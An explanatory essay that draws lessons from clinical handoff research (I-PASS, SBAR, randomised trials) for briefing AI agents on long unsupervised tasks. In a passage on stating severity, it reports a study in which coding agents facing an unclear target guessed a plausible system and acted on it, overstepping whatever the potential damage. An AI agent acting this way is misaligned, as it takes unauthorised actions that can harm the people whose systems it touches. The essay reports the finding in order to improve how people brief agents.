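# Lessons from clinical handoffs for briefing AI agents before unsupervised work

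## What a clinical handoff is and how far it resembles briefing an AI agent

A clinical handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for ongoing care from one clinician to another. British clinicians mostly call it handover, and American residents often call it sign-out. It happens at every change of shift, so a patient who spends a week in hospital is handed off a dozen times or more. The handoff review in *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a series of patient-safety reports from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines a handoff as a transfer of authority as well as information and responsibility. Authority matters because the receiver has to order tests and change treatments without asking first.

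The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has listed better handoffs as a national goal since 2006. By its count, communication failures, at handoffs and elsewhere, played a part in 30 percent of malpractice claims and in more than 1,700 deaths over five years.

Someone who leaves an AI agent to work unsupervised has a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as files, browsers and databases. The person is the sender and the agent is the receiver. The briefing is everything the sender tells the agent about one task before it starts, and it serves the same purpose as the handoff on a ward. The closest clinical parallel is the handoff at a change of shift, where the patient stays in place and only the doctor changes. A transfer between units, such as from the emergency room to a ward, is a less close parallel because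 the illness has usually changed and a new team takes over with a different kind of care.

### One evening on a ward

*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine at Vancouver General Hospital, where the researchers ran a trial in early 2013. By day, six teams looked after 100 to 110 medical patients. Each team had an attending physician (the senior doctor in charge), one to four residents (doctors in specialist training) and a few students. At 18:00 all six teams handed over to one senior resident, who covered all the patients until 07:00.

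Under the ward's usual practice, handoffs were mostly spoken, with 52 percent by phone and 38 percent face to face. Many hospitals add a written sign-out sheet with a few lines on each patient, and anyone with time can also read the chart.

The ward had too many patients for the day teams to discuss them all. They formally handed over about 47 patients per 1,000 patient-nights under usual practice and about 63 where the researchers had trained the residents, or five to six a night with a hundred-odd patients on the ward. The trained residents' rule was to hand over anyone who had test results pending, was in a high-acuity unit, had abnormal vital signs in the past day, had arrived in the past day, or was dying.

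Much of the night's work came from patients nobody had mentioned to the night doctors. They logged 1,150 patient encounters over the trial, and only 473 were formal handoffs. The other 677, roughly eight a night, began some other way, for instance with a nurse's question. Over about twelve weeks, the researchers counted 113 instances of overnight blood tests, 71 of intravenous fluids and 17 of antibiotics, and 15 patients went to intensive care during the night. The day team had probably settled some of these decisions in advance; Tam and colleagues suggest that some blood transfusions followed an instruction to transfuse if the haemoglobin result came back at a certain level. An if-then instruction like this, for something that may happen while the sender is away, is a contingency plan. For the other decisions, the night doctor had to rely on judgment and the chart alone.

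The night doctor is not entirely alone, and can usually reach someone more senior. *By the Light of Day*, a study of overnight admissions at a 183-bed American hospital, describes a 13-hour night shift on which a resident supervises the intern who covers the wards, and an attending physician is in the building. But the night doctor usually cannot ask the person who spent the day with the patient, because that person has gone home.

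Handoffs also take place in less than ideal conditions. In a survey of neurosurgery residents, *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery*, 55 percent reported three or more interruptions in an average handoff, and 63 percent had never been formally taught how to give one.

### I-PASS and SBAR

A handoff structure sets what the sender covers and in what order. I-PASS has the best evidence behind it. AHRQ's reviewers found moderate-certainty evidence that it improves patient outcomes, and low-certainty evidence for the shorter SBAR. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. The table uses the outline in AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS*, filled in for an invented patient.

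| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | One of three labels: stable, "watcher" or unstable | Watcher |
| Patient summary | Who the patient is, what led to admission, treatment so far, current assessment and plan | Man of 71 with heart failure, came in yesterday with pneumonia. On antibiotics and 2 litres of oxygen a minute. No fever since noon. |
| Action list | Jobs to do, each with a time and an owner | Night doctor: check the 21:00 potassium result and give potassium if it is below 3.5. Day team: follow up the blood cultures tomorrow. |
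| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What is going on, what might happen, and what to do then | He got worse quickly last night. If he needs more than 4 litres of oxygen, order a chest X-ray and call the critical care team. Go easy on fluids because of his heart. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the key actions | The night doctor names him as the one to watch, restates the potassium check and the 4-litre limit, and asks whether he would want intensive care. He would. |

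"Watcher" is the least obvious of the labels. It means that the patient is all right for now but the sender is uneasy about him, which gives the receiver a reason to check on him before anyone calls. In the last part, the receiver does more than in a read-back, where he only repeats a message so that the sender can correct it. In the example, this part also reveals that the first four leave out the patient's wishes about intensive care, which the night doctor may need to know.

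SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It suits a message about one problem, and nurses use it a lot, often on the phone to a doctor. A nurse calling at 02:00 about the same man would start with the situation (he is on five litres and breathing fast), give the background (pneumonia, heart failure, admitted yesterday), offer an assessment (he is getting worse) and end with a recommendation (come and see him now). SBAR has no step for if-then plans, and its basic form has none for the receiver's reply. These omissions hardly matter in a call about something happening now, but they matter more when one person is taking over for thirteen hours.

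### How an agent gets its instructions

An agent often starts with a context file, which is written for a whole project rather than for the task in hand. The agent reads this file, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every task. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of such files in open-source projects, describes them as persistent long-term memory because developers write down their testing commands and coding conventions once instead of explaining them in every session. The files can be very short; the one for a Python bioinformatics library had 21 lines in three sections. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public GitHub repositories that include a context file. The closest equivalent on a ward is the set of standing protocols, which staff don't repeat at each handoff.

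The agent receives the briefing, which may be one sentence or several pages, in addition to the context file. Both go into the agent's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, along with every file the agent opens and every result its tools return. The window has a fixed limit, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and quality begins to decline before the agent reaches it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. It describes every added token as drawing on an "attention budget". This happens partly because the models relate each token to every other. With *n* tokens there are *n*² pairs, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs.

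When a long run is about to fill the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the agent's working history with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes this summary itself. It keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose subtle details whose importance only becomes apparent later. A remark in the briefing that looked minor at the start may therefore be summarized two or three times before the last hours of a run, and may be lost along the way.

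A lead agent can also give parts of its task to subagents. Each subagent starts with a clean context window, so it depends on what the lead agent passes to it. It may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 or 2,000. The assignment and the summary are both handoffs too, and the person who wrote the original briefing may never read either.

### Longer runs put more weight on the briefing

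METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures an agent's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

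METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people do. A 27-hour task might therefore occupy an agent for about as long as a night shift, or less. The exact figure is also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. If the same holds for the newer tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

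The more important caveat for anyone writing a briefing is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that an agent (or a contractor hired for comparison) can start without prior context. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing codebase. The horizon is therefore closer to what an agent can do with a good briefing than to what it can do in ordinary delegation, where only the sender knows some of what the task requires.

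A gap of that kind does more damage as runs get longer. If an agent misunderstands a ten-minute job, the sender loses ten minutes and finds out right away, but an agent that misunderstands an overnight job builds hours of further work on the mistake. Senders are also dividing their attention among more sessions. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that its researchers often had several sessions going at once. Someone has to define the task for each session.

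### Where the comparison holds

A night doctor and an AI agent both act for hours on the information the sender gave them. The doctor can wake a senior colleague, and the agent can stop and ask if its setup allows it. But waking a colleague interrupts their sleep, and an agent that stops with a question at one in the morning may sit idle until eight. So both will settle many doubts without the sender.

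The sender also knows things that the record lacks. A day doctor's chart includes the patient's blood pressures, but probably not the fact that he never complains until he is very ill. Anthropic's guide describes the same problem in instructions for agents, where people sometimes wrongly assume that the agent shares their context. Telling the receiver everything wouldn't solve the problem, because a full account of what a doctor learned in one shift would take far too long to give and would make the few important facts hard to find.

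In both settings, errors surface late, often some steps removed from their cause. According to AHRQ's review, a failed handoff typically contributes to a cascade of failures and is seldom the sole cause of harm, which makes the damage hard to measure. Tam and colleagues had to search the notes and orders from the 48 hours after a handoff to catch errors that might trace back to it. An agent's wrong assumption can likewise go unnoticed in finished work until somebody uses that work.

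### Where it breaks

The night doctor in Vancouver was a physician in the third to fifth year of postgraduate training, who could walk over and look at the patient. A receiver like this makes up for much of what the sender leaves out. The ward relied on this, because nobody gave a formal handoff for about 19 in 20 patient-nights. An AI agent may have wider general knowledge than the person briefing it, but METR compares its local knowledge to that of a new hire or a freelance contractor. A briefing therefore has to spell out things that no day doctor would think to mention.

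Another difference is that a clinical handoff transfers responsibility. The night doctor is licensed and legally accountable for what happens on the shift. An agent receives information and as much authority as the person delegating allows, but that person remains responsible. They therefore have more reason than a day doctor to set limits beforehand and check the work afterwards.

Some of the differences favour the agent. One doctor cannot read 105 charts in an evening, but an agent can open every file in a project, so a briefing can point to a document that a handoff would have to summarise. The agent still cannot hold all those files in its context window at once, and somebody has to indicate which ones matter. A written briefing also has no real equivalent of the interruptions that the neurosurgery residents complained of. However, the receiver of a handoff can ask what a phrase meant,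 whereas an agent usually cannot ask about a briefing unless the sender arranges for a reply.

The most useful difference is that a sender can run an agent many times on the same briefing. METR runs every task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Someone who rewrites a briefing can check in an afternoon whether the agent's results change. A hospital cannot repeat a patient's night, and the Vancouver trial, with 8,652 patient-nights, recorded only five preventable adverse events (harm that resulted from an error in care) among the patients whose charts its reviewers checked. Most of the evidence for applying lessons from wards to agents is still by analogy, and results from experiments on agents should take precedence where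 they exist.

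## Whether a fixed structure reduces errors

Hospitals have at least a dozen handoff structures to choose from, but researchers have tested very few of them on patients. In *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, the journal version of AHRQ's review, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) looked for studies that measured patient safety when staff used any of 12 structures. They found ten studies of I-PASS and its variants, two earlier reviews and two newer studies of SBAR, and only one study of any other structure.

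There is good evidence that a fixed structure makes handoffs more complete. It is less certain that this reduces harm to patients. The favourable results come almost entirely from the people who developed I-PASS, and neither of the two randomised trials of I-PASS found a significant effect on patients.

### The I-PASS studies

I-PASS began when two paediatricians, Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer, noticed that residents learned standard templates for taking a patient's history and presenting a case on rounds, but had none for the change of shift (Fliesler, 2022, *Improved hospital 'handoffs' cut adverse events by almost half*). They and their colleagues tried a forerunner on two general wards at Boston Children's Hospital. They then revised it, introduced it at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, and published the results as *Changes in medical errors after implementation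 of a handoff program* (2014).

Both studies compared error rates before and after the change. In the larger one, each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. A medical error here means any failure in the process of care, whether or not it hurt the patient.

| Study and outcome | Before (per 100 admissions) | After (per 100 admissions) | Absolute change |
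|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 1,255 admissions: medical errors | 33.8 | 18.3 | One fewer per 6 or 7 admissions |
| One hospital: preventable adverse events | 3.3 | 1.5 | One fewer per 56 admissions |
| Nine hospitals, 10,740 admissions: medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | One fewer per 18 admissions |
| Nine hospitals: preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 | One fewer per 71 admissions |
| Nine hospitals: non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 | No significant change |

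At the nine hospitals, errors fell by 23 percent and preventable adverse events by 30 percent. On a ward with 1,000 admissions a year, that would mean 57 fewer errors and 14 fewer preventable adverse events. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The last row of the table supports the researchers' case. The rate of adverse events that involved no error, such as unpredictable allergic reactions, barely changed. Better handoffs shouldn't prevent these events, but their rate would probably have fallen too if the second group of patients had been healthier or the reviewers had become more lenient.

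Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the hospital that improved most, they fell from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, while at another they rose from 22 to 26, which could be chance. Without the hospital that improved most, the overall reduction would be about 17 percent. The researchers could not explain why errors did not clearly fall at three hospitals, even though handoffs improved at all nine.

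Medication errors made up about half of the total and hardly changed (12.0 per 100 admissions before, 11.1 after), while diagnostic errors fell by about a third, from 3.3 to 2.1. This roughly fits the idea that a better handoff helps the night doctor understand the patient but does little to prevent slips in writing prescriptions. The number of errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, which is harder to believe, and some of that drop may come from how the reviewers sorted the errors.

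The same group then tried I-PASS with less support from researchers and with adult patients as well as children. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, that introduced it between 2015 and 2017. This time, residents were surveyed monthly on how many patients had come to harm because of a problematic handoff during their latest stint on the ward, usually two to four weeks. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per resident per year and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3, about 47 percent in each case.

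The reduction is larger than in the nine-hospital study, but the evidence for it is weaker. Only 58.6 percent of residents answered the survey, and just 245 of the 1,942 responses came from before the change. The residents knew which period they were in, and the survey asked them to judge whether a handoff was to blame, so months of training in a better method may have made them less likely to blame one. The hospitals were also unusually willing, since the researchers chose 32 of 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support. In the community hospitals alone, the fall in reported harm was not statistically significant.

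The figures on completeness are more convincing. The share of spoken handoff sessions observed by faculty that usually or always included all five parts of I-PASS rose from 20 percent before the programme to 66 percent afterwards. For written handoffs, the share rose from 10 to 74 percent. The observers also knew which period they were in, but it is much easier to tell whether a handoff includes a contingency plan than whether it harmed someone.

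### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a programme from other changes during the same months. A hospital may start another safety project or replace its record system, and doctors may take more care because they know somebody is counting their errors.

The nine-hospital study dealt with some of these problems. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event was less likely to explain the result, and the two physicians who classified each incident did not know whether it happened before or after the change. But the nurses who collected the incidents did know, as did the residents, whose daily reports supplied some of the incidents. The classification was also partly a matter of opinion, since the two physicians agreed at first on about 70 percent of incidents and settled the rest by discussion.

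Six of the 32-hospital study's authors also hold equity in the I-PASS Patient Safety Institute, a company that trains hospitals in the method. Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events by almost half* lists Landrigan, the study's senior author, as a co-founder and board member, and Fliesler reported in 2022 that the company was working with about 50 hospitals. Starmer and colleagues point out that they designed the study before anyone had thought of the company, and that statisticians with no ties to it did the analysis. Independent analysis guards against bias in the calculations but can't correct for bias in the residents' answers.

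*Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, another before-and-after audit, from a teaching hospital in Sudan, also reports that handoffs became more complete. More studies like this would not help much. Randomised trials by people outside the original group would be more useful, and there are two.

### The two randomised trials

Both trials used a stepped-wedge design. Every unit starts with its usual handoffs, and the units then switch to the new method one after another in random order. By comparing units that have switched with units that have not yet switched on the same date, the researchers can separate the effect of the new method from a general trend.

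In one trial, published in 2018, a University of Washington team led by Parent and LaGrone tested I-PASS in eight intensive care units. Clinicians felt inadequately prepared for their shift because of a poor handoff in 10.2 percent of cases under the usual practice and 7.2 percent with I-PASS. With I-PASS, doctors also placed fewer orders in the two hours before morning rounds, when the incoming team often has to make up for things the night resident missed (UW Medicine's *Protocol improves ICU patient hand-offs at shift changes*). However, the trial found no link between I-PASS and improvements in length of stay, time on a ventilator, or how often doctors had to put a breathing tube back in (*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, summarized on PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety website).

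The other trial took place in six paediatric intensive care units in Argentina in 2018 and 2019. The researchers introduced a Spanish version of the whole programme, with a workshop, role-play, posters and feedback on observed handoffs. Handoffs became more complete on every item. Reviewers then searched 1,465 patient records for signs of harm and found 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days under both the old method and the new one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 percent fewer events to 34 percent more. The trial therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but a 30 percent reduction like the one at the nine hospitals lies just outside the interval.

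Some non-randomised work also shows better handoffs without a measurable gain for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that eight of nine handoff elements clearly improved, but readmissions and complications such as urinary tract infections did not change significantly. NHS Scotland's *Handover communication*, a national guideline, concludes that structured handovers improve the quality and quantity of the information passed on, but that the evidence for an effect on outcomes such as mortality is not robust.

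McCarthy and colleagues reply that many of these outcomes were too insensitive to show a benefit. How long a patient stays in intensive care depends mainly on the illness, so a handoff programme could prevent a fair number of errors without changing the average stay. This is a good answer to the Washington trial and the orthopaedic study.

It is a weaker answer to the Argentine trial, which measured preventable adverse events, the same kind of outcome that had fallen by 30 percent at the nine hospitals. The two studies differed mainly in how they found these events. The Argentine reviewers relied on medical records, whereas the nine-hospital study also used incident reports and asked nurses and residents about errors, which should have caught some that were never recorded. But a count that depends on staff reports is also more prone to bias when staff know that the new programme has started.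 The larger effect at the nine hospitals could reflect better detection, biased reporting or both, and the two studies can't show which.

The Argentine result has other possible explanations. Staff in intensive care watch patients closely and may catch a mistake from a bad handoff before it does harm. Some units had used the new method for only four months when the trial ended. The researchers had also planned the trial to detect a drop from 12 to 4.5 percent, which is much larger than the nine-hospital results gave reason to expect.

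One can also argue that hospitals should adopt I-PASS without waiting for better trials. Handoffs omit important information, a structure demonstrably reduces the omissions, and nobody has found that it harms patients. A randomised trial is also poorly suited to studying a change in how a whole ward works, because the effect depends on leadership, local habits and what else the hospital is doing. This is a reasonable argument for adopting a structure, but it isn't evidence of how many errors the structure prevents. The full programme is also a lot of work, and *I-PASS Reduces Harm and Improves Communication*, a trade-press article, puts the time needed at two or three years. In that article, Landrigan says that effective implementation reduces harmful errors by 30 to 50 percent in almost any setting, which is hard to reconcile with the Argentine trial.

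### The evidence on SBAR

Two systematic reviews cover most of the research on SBAR. According to McCarthy and colleagues' summary, Müller and colleagues (2018) found 11 studies that measured patient outcomes, five of which reported a significant improvement. Only five of the 11 studies focused on handoffs, and four of those reported better patient safety. The rest examined communication in general or nurses phoning doctors when a patient's condition changed. The outcomes ranged from falls to deaths, most of the studies used a before-and-after design, and Müller and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as low.

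Lo and colleagues (2021) asked whether people who have learned SBAR use it. They reviewed 28 controlled studies and found large improvements only in classrooms and small to moderate ones on wards. Ten of the studies measured clinical outcomes, but none of those ten measured how well staff followed SBAR or whether their communication became clearer. Where outcomes did not improve, it is therefore unclear whether SBAR was ineffective or staff did not use it.

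A randomised trial in seven German intensive care wards tested ISBAR3, a longer version that adds identification at the start and read-back and risk at the end. Doctors used it as a tablet checklist during shift changes. In the comparison periods, they used the same tablet with a checklist on matters such as vaccination, insurance and contact persons, so any effect of having a new device or taking part in a study should have been similar in both. Across 1,038 admissions and 61 doctors, the trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care.

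The trial found a difference in organ-failure scores during the first 24 hours, but the two versions of the US review disagree about whether the scores were better with ISBAR3 (*Making Healthcare Safer IV*) or worse (the journal article). The journal article also reports no difference at later time points, so the early difference should carry little weight either way.

### Why I-PASS gets the higher rating

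AHRQ's reviewers rated the evidence with a modified version of GRADE, a standard system for judging how certain a finding is. A moderate rating means they are moderately confident in an effect, whatever its size. Evidence from before-and-after studies starts with a low rating.

The reviewers raised their rating of I-PASS from low to moderate because the studies set out a theory of how the programme should work and described the hospitals and how staff put it into practice. Another reason was that similar measures had improved safety in other fields, such as air travel. In their discussion, they also cite the large multi-hospital studies and the repeated finding that I-PASS improves the information in handoffs. They left SBAR's rating at low, in agreement with Müller and colleagues.

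Much of this reasoning is about whether I-PASS ought to work, and it adds no new measurements of harm to patients. The analogy with air travel applies about equally well to SBAR. Someone who gives more weight to the randomised trials could reasonably rate I-PASS low as well. The moderate rating seems defensible as a judgment that I-PASS probably helps, but not as confirmation of the 30 percent figure.

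None of the newer studies in the review tested I-PASS against SBAR, so the difference in their ratings does not reflect a direct comparison. The outcome evidence for I-PASS comes only from doctors, while most of the evidence for SBAR comes from nurses, and McCarthy and colleagues note that nobody has established whether results for one profession apply to the other. Applying them to AI agents is a much larger extrapolation.

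### The bundle problem

The studies of I-PASS tested the five headings as part of a much larger programme. At the nine hospitals, the mnemonic was one of seven elements. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop on teamwork and handoffs, practised in a one-hour role-play session and had a computer module for independent study. Faculty were also trained, and used observation forms to give residents feedback on real handoffs. A campaign with a logo and posters promoted the programme. The hospitals also built the I-PASS headings into their electronic records or word-processor templates.

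Any of these elements could have reduced errors. A resident who knows that a senior doctor may be listening has a reason to prepare, whatever headings he uses. The researchers combined the elements because bundles had worked in other areas of patient safety, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell which ones mattered most.

The single-hospital study used a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, which gives a hint about whether the headings themselves matter. The sender first says whether the patient is very sick or has a do-not-resuscitate order, then covers who the patient is, how the hospital stay has gone, what changed that day, the patient's general condition, what might happen overnight and how to respond, and the jobs left to do. The question mark stands for the receiver's questions. Errors fell by 46 percent, twice the reduction at the nine hospitals with I-PASS. The comparison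 is loose, because the hospital started with a higher error rate and also moved its handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged separate handoffs into one for the whole team. Still, it gives no reason to think that the particular letters of I-PASS are essential. Both mnemonics cover how sick the patient is, what has happened, what might happen and what to do then, and which jobs remain. They differ most clearly at the end, where the receiver asks questions under SIGNOUT? and restates the plan under I-PASS.

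The German trial comes closest of these studies to testing a form by itself. The doctors got a checklist and brief instructions for using the tablet, without the workshops and coaching that came with I-PASS. The trial found no clear benefit for patients. This is a reason to doubt that introducing a template alone will help, but a weak one, because deaths and length of stay are insensitive measures in this trial too.

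### What this means for choosing a briefing template

None of these studies involved an AI agent. A person who copies the I-PASS headings into a briefing template is also adopting only the easiest part of the programme and leaving out most of what the hospitals did. The 23 or 30 percent reduction in errors at the nine hospitals is therefore not enough reason to expect a similar reduction from the template.

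Some of the missing parts matter less for an agent. A hospital has to persuade hundreds of busy people to change a habit, whereas software can block a task from starting until the sender has filled in every field, and the agent doesn't need reminders to read them. Required fields only partly solve the separate problem of whether people keep to a structure over time. A sender can also fill in a field with something useless, such as writing "If anything goes wrong, use your judgment" as the contingency plan.

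Much of the work in the hospitals went into improving what senders said and wrote. In the 32-hospital study, the share of observed spoken handoffs that usually or always had high-quality if-then plans rose from 29 to 78 percent after months of observation and feedback. The equivalent for agents would be to give senders worked examples and have someone comment on a sample of their briefings. This part of the hospital programme is easy to drop, and nobody knows how much of the benefit depended on it.

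I-PASS is a better starting point than SBAR for a long unsupervised task, mainly because it includes if-then plans and a reply from the receiver, which basic SBAR lacks. The difference in their evidence ratings is a minor reason. SBAR would still suit an agent's request for a decision in the middle of a run. The studies don't show that the wording or order of the headings matters, so a sender can rename "illness severity" or add a heading without contradicting them.

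A template may reduce some kinds of errors more than others. At the nine hospitals, diagnostic errors fell but medication errors hardly did. If agents follow the same pattern, a better briefing will reduce mistakes that come from misunderstanding the task, but will do much less to prevent bugs in otherwise sensible code, which tests and reviews would still have to catch.

An effect the size of the one the nine hospitals reported would be hard to notice in everyday use. Suppose that 24.5 percent of an agent's runs contain a serious error with the old briefing and 18.8 percent with the new one. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level) would take about 800 independent runs with each briefing. A person who delegates a few tasks a day therefore has very little evidence about whether the new template helps, even if it feels helpful.

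For short tasks with automatic grading, though, 800 runs may be affordable, and such an experiment avoids several weaknesses of the hospital studies. The experimenter can assign briefings at random and hide from the grader which version the agent received. The experimenter can also remove one heading at a time and see whether the results get worse, which would separate effects that the I-PASS studies could only measure together.

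## Choosing what the briefing and the context file should contain

A template gives the sender headings, but the sender still has to decide what to write under them. Doctors regularly leave out facts that the night doctor needs. Experiments on AI agents show that one missing fact can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise do.

### What clinicians leave out

In the spring of 2006, researchers recorded eight teams of doctors handing over patients on the medical wards of an American teaching hospital that gave no training in handoffs. The 503 spoken handoffs typically lasted 35 seconds each. The outgoing doctors described the patient's current condition in only half of them, and in 38 percent of the written sheets. Even with speech and writing combined, only 62 percent of handoffs covered the patient's condition, the course of the hospital stay and whether there was anything to do overnight.

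Omissions depended more on familiarity with the patient and on experience than on lack of time. One sender covered the diagnosis, history, medications, resuscitation status, current condition and overnight jobs in 42 seconds. Interns (doctors in their first year of residency) described the current condition of 57 percent of their own patients but 43 percent of patients they were handing over for another intern. The figure was 63 percent when a senior resident was in the room and 46 percent when only interns were present. Receivers seldom made up for the gaps, and they asked no questions in 59 percent of handoffs. AHRQ PSNet's *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care* summarizes a companion analysis, in which omissions may have contributed to delayed diagnosis and treatment, near misses and repeated work.

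Interviews at the University of Chicago in 2004 give a better idea of which omissions do harm. Researchers asked 26 interns whether anything bad had happened, or nearly happened, because of a poor handoff on the previous shift. They described 25 incidents. The most common omission was an active medical problem. One intern took more than six calls about a patient whose blood pressure often went above 200, and learned from the chart that this had gone on for two days.

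The interns also described the worst such event they had been involved in over the past year. In seven of these 21 events, the sender had not mentioned an active problem. In five, the written sheet did not say that the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order, and staff tried to resuscitate the patient. These accounts rely on the interns' memory and their view of what went wrong, so they can't show how often such events happen. But they show why some omissions are worse than others. The intern with the blood pressure calls could take the time to look up the missing fact, while staff don't search for a do-not-resuscitate order when a patient's heart has stopped.

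Some omissions are deliberate. Rattray, Flanagan and colleagues (2019), in *Do You Know What I Know?*, interviewed 35 residents at three American veterans' hospitals about how they decide what to pass on. The residents adjusted the content to what they assumed about the receiver's training and how much detail the receiver wanted. They gave more history to the night team than to the day team, and more detail about sicker patients. This is sensible when the assumptions are right, but the assumptions are usually unspoken, so the receiver can't correct them.

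Someone briefing an agent has even less basis for judging what the recipient knows than a resident, who has at least met most of the colleagues who cover the night. An agent can write so fluently about databases in general that the sender easily overestimates what it knows about the specific database it will work on. A sender who thinks "it will know that" should therefore treat that as a guess and ask where the agent could have learned it.

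Instructions to leave something alone are also easy to forget, because they aren't jobs on the list. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, one trainee asked for handoffs to include "Things NOT to change overnight". Another described the confusion when a patient became unstable and the handoff had left out whether to resuscitate.

### Stating the severity first

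I-PASS puts illness severity first, but doctors don't usually start there. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, 97 percent of handoffs began with the patient summary and 2.5 percent with severity. About half ended with severity, and 54 percent did not mention anything that might happen later.

Some evidence suggests that a severity rating changes the receiver's judgment. Phillips, Yuen and colleagues (2012), in *Supplementing Cross-Cover Communication with the Patient Acuity Rating*, tested a seven-point scale on which doctors rate how likely a patient is to get worse. They gave 48 interns real, anonymized handoffs and asked how they would respond to imagined overnight calls about those patients. The interns then saw the rating from the patient's own team and answered again. They changed their level of concern in 47.9 percent of cases, and in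 48.7 percent they changed their view of how important it was to see the patient immediately. New interns changed their answers more often than experienced ones.

The study shows that the rating gave the interns information that the rest of the handoff did not. The scenarios were hypothetical and had no outcomes, so the study doesn't show that the new answers were better. It also tested only adding a rating, not moving it to the top. The interns had on average rated the patients as slightly sicker than the teams did (4.2 against 3.8), so the teams' ratings may have reassured them as often as they alarmed them. A rating helps only if it is accurate. An earlier study of 1,663 patients found that ratings on this scale did track the risk of deterioration, with senior doctors' ratings predicting it best and residents' worst.

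In a briefing for an agent, the equivalent is a sentence about what damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. But the agent may not draw the right conclusion from it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing (2026)* tested agents on incomplete instructions for managing servers and software. The experiment varied how clear the intention was, how clearly the instruction identified the target system, and how much damage a wrong action could do. When the target was unclear, agents often picked a plausible one from what they could see and acted on it. The potential damage made almost no difference to whether they overstepped.

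That experiment varied the actual stakes but did not test an explicit warning, so a warning might still help. It takes only one sentence and belongs at the top, where a person who later reviews the briefing will also see it. But a sender should not expect the agent to work out the right precautions from "be careful, this is important". If the stakes put certain records off limits, the briefing should name them.

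### Deleting facts from tasks that agents could do

The most direct evidence on what a briefing needs comes from experiments that take a complete briefing and remove parts of it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with tasks from three existing benchmarks. They kept only tasks on which agents had done reasonably well with full instructions, so that a failure afterwards would probably be due to the missing information. A language model then split each briefing into separate facts and sorted them into four kinds:

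- **Goal:** what to produce and what counts as finished, such as a spreadsheet with a column for each employee's total earnings.
- **Constraint:** rules, limits and methods, such as "only active customers" or "round to two decimal places".
- **Input:** which file, database or version to use.
- **Context:** background that the instructions rely on, such as what the company means by a "qualified lead".

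The researchers deleted one or two facts from each task, smoothed the wording and ran the agents again. The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require several software tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. In the columns marked "could ask", the agent could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing facts.

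| Model | Full briefing | One fact missing | One missing, could ask | Two facts missing | Two missing, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

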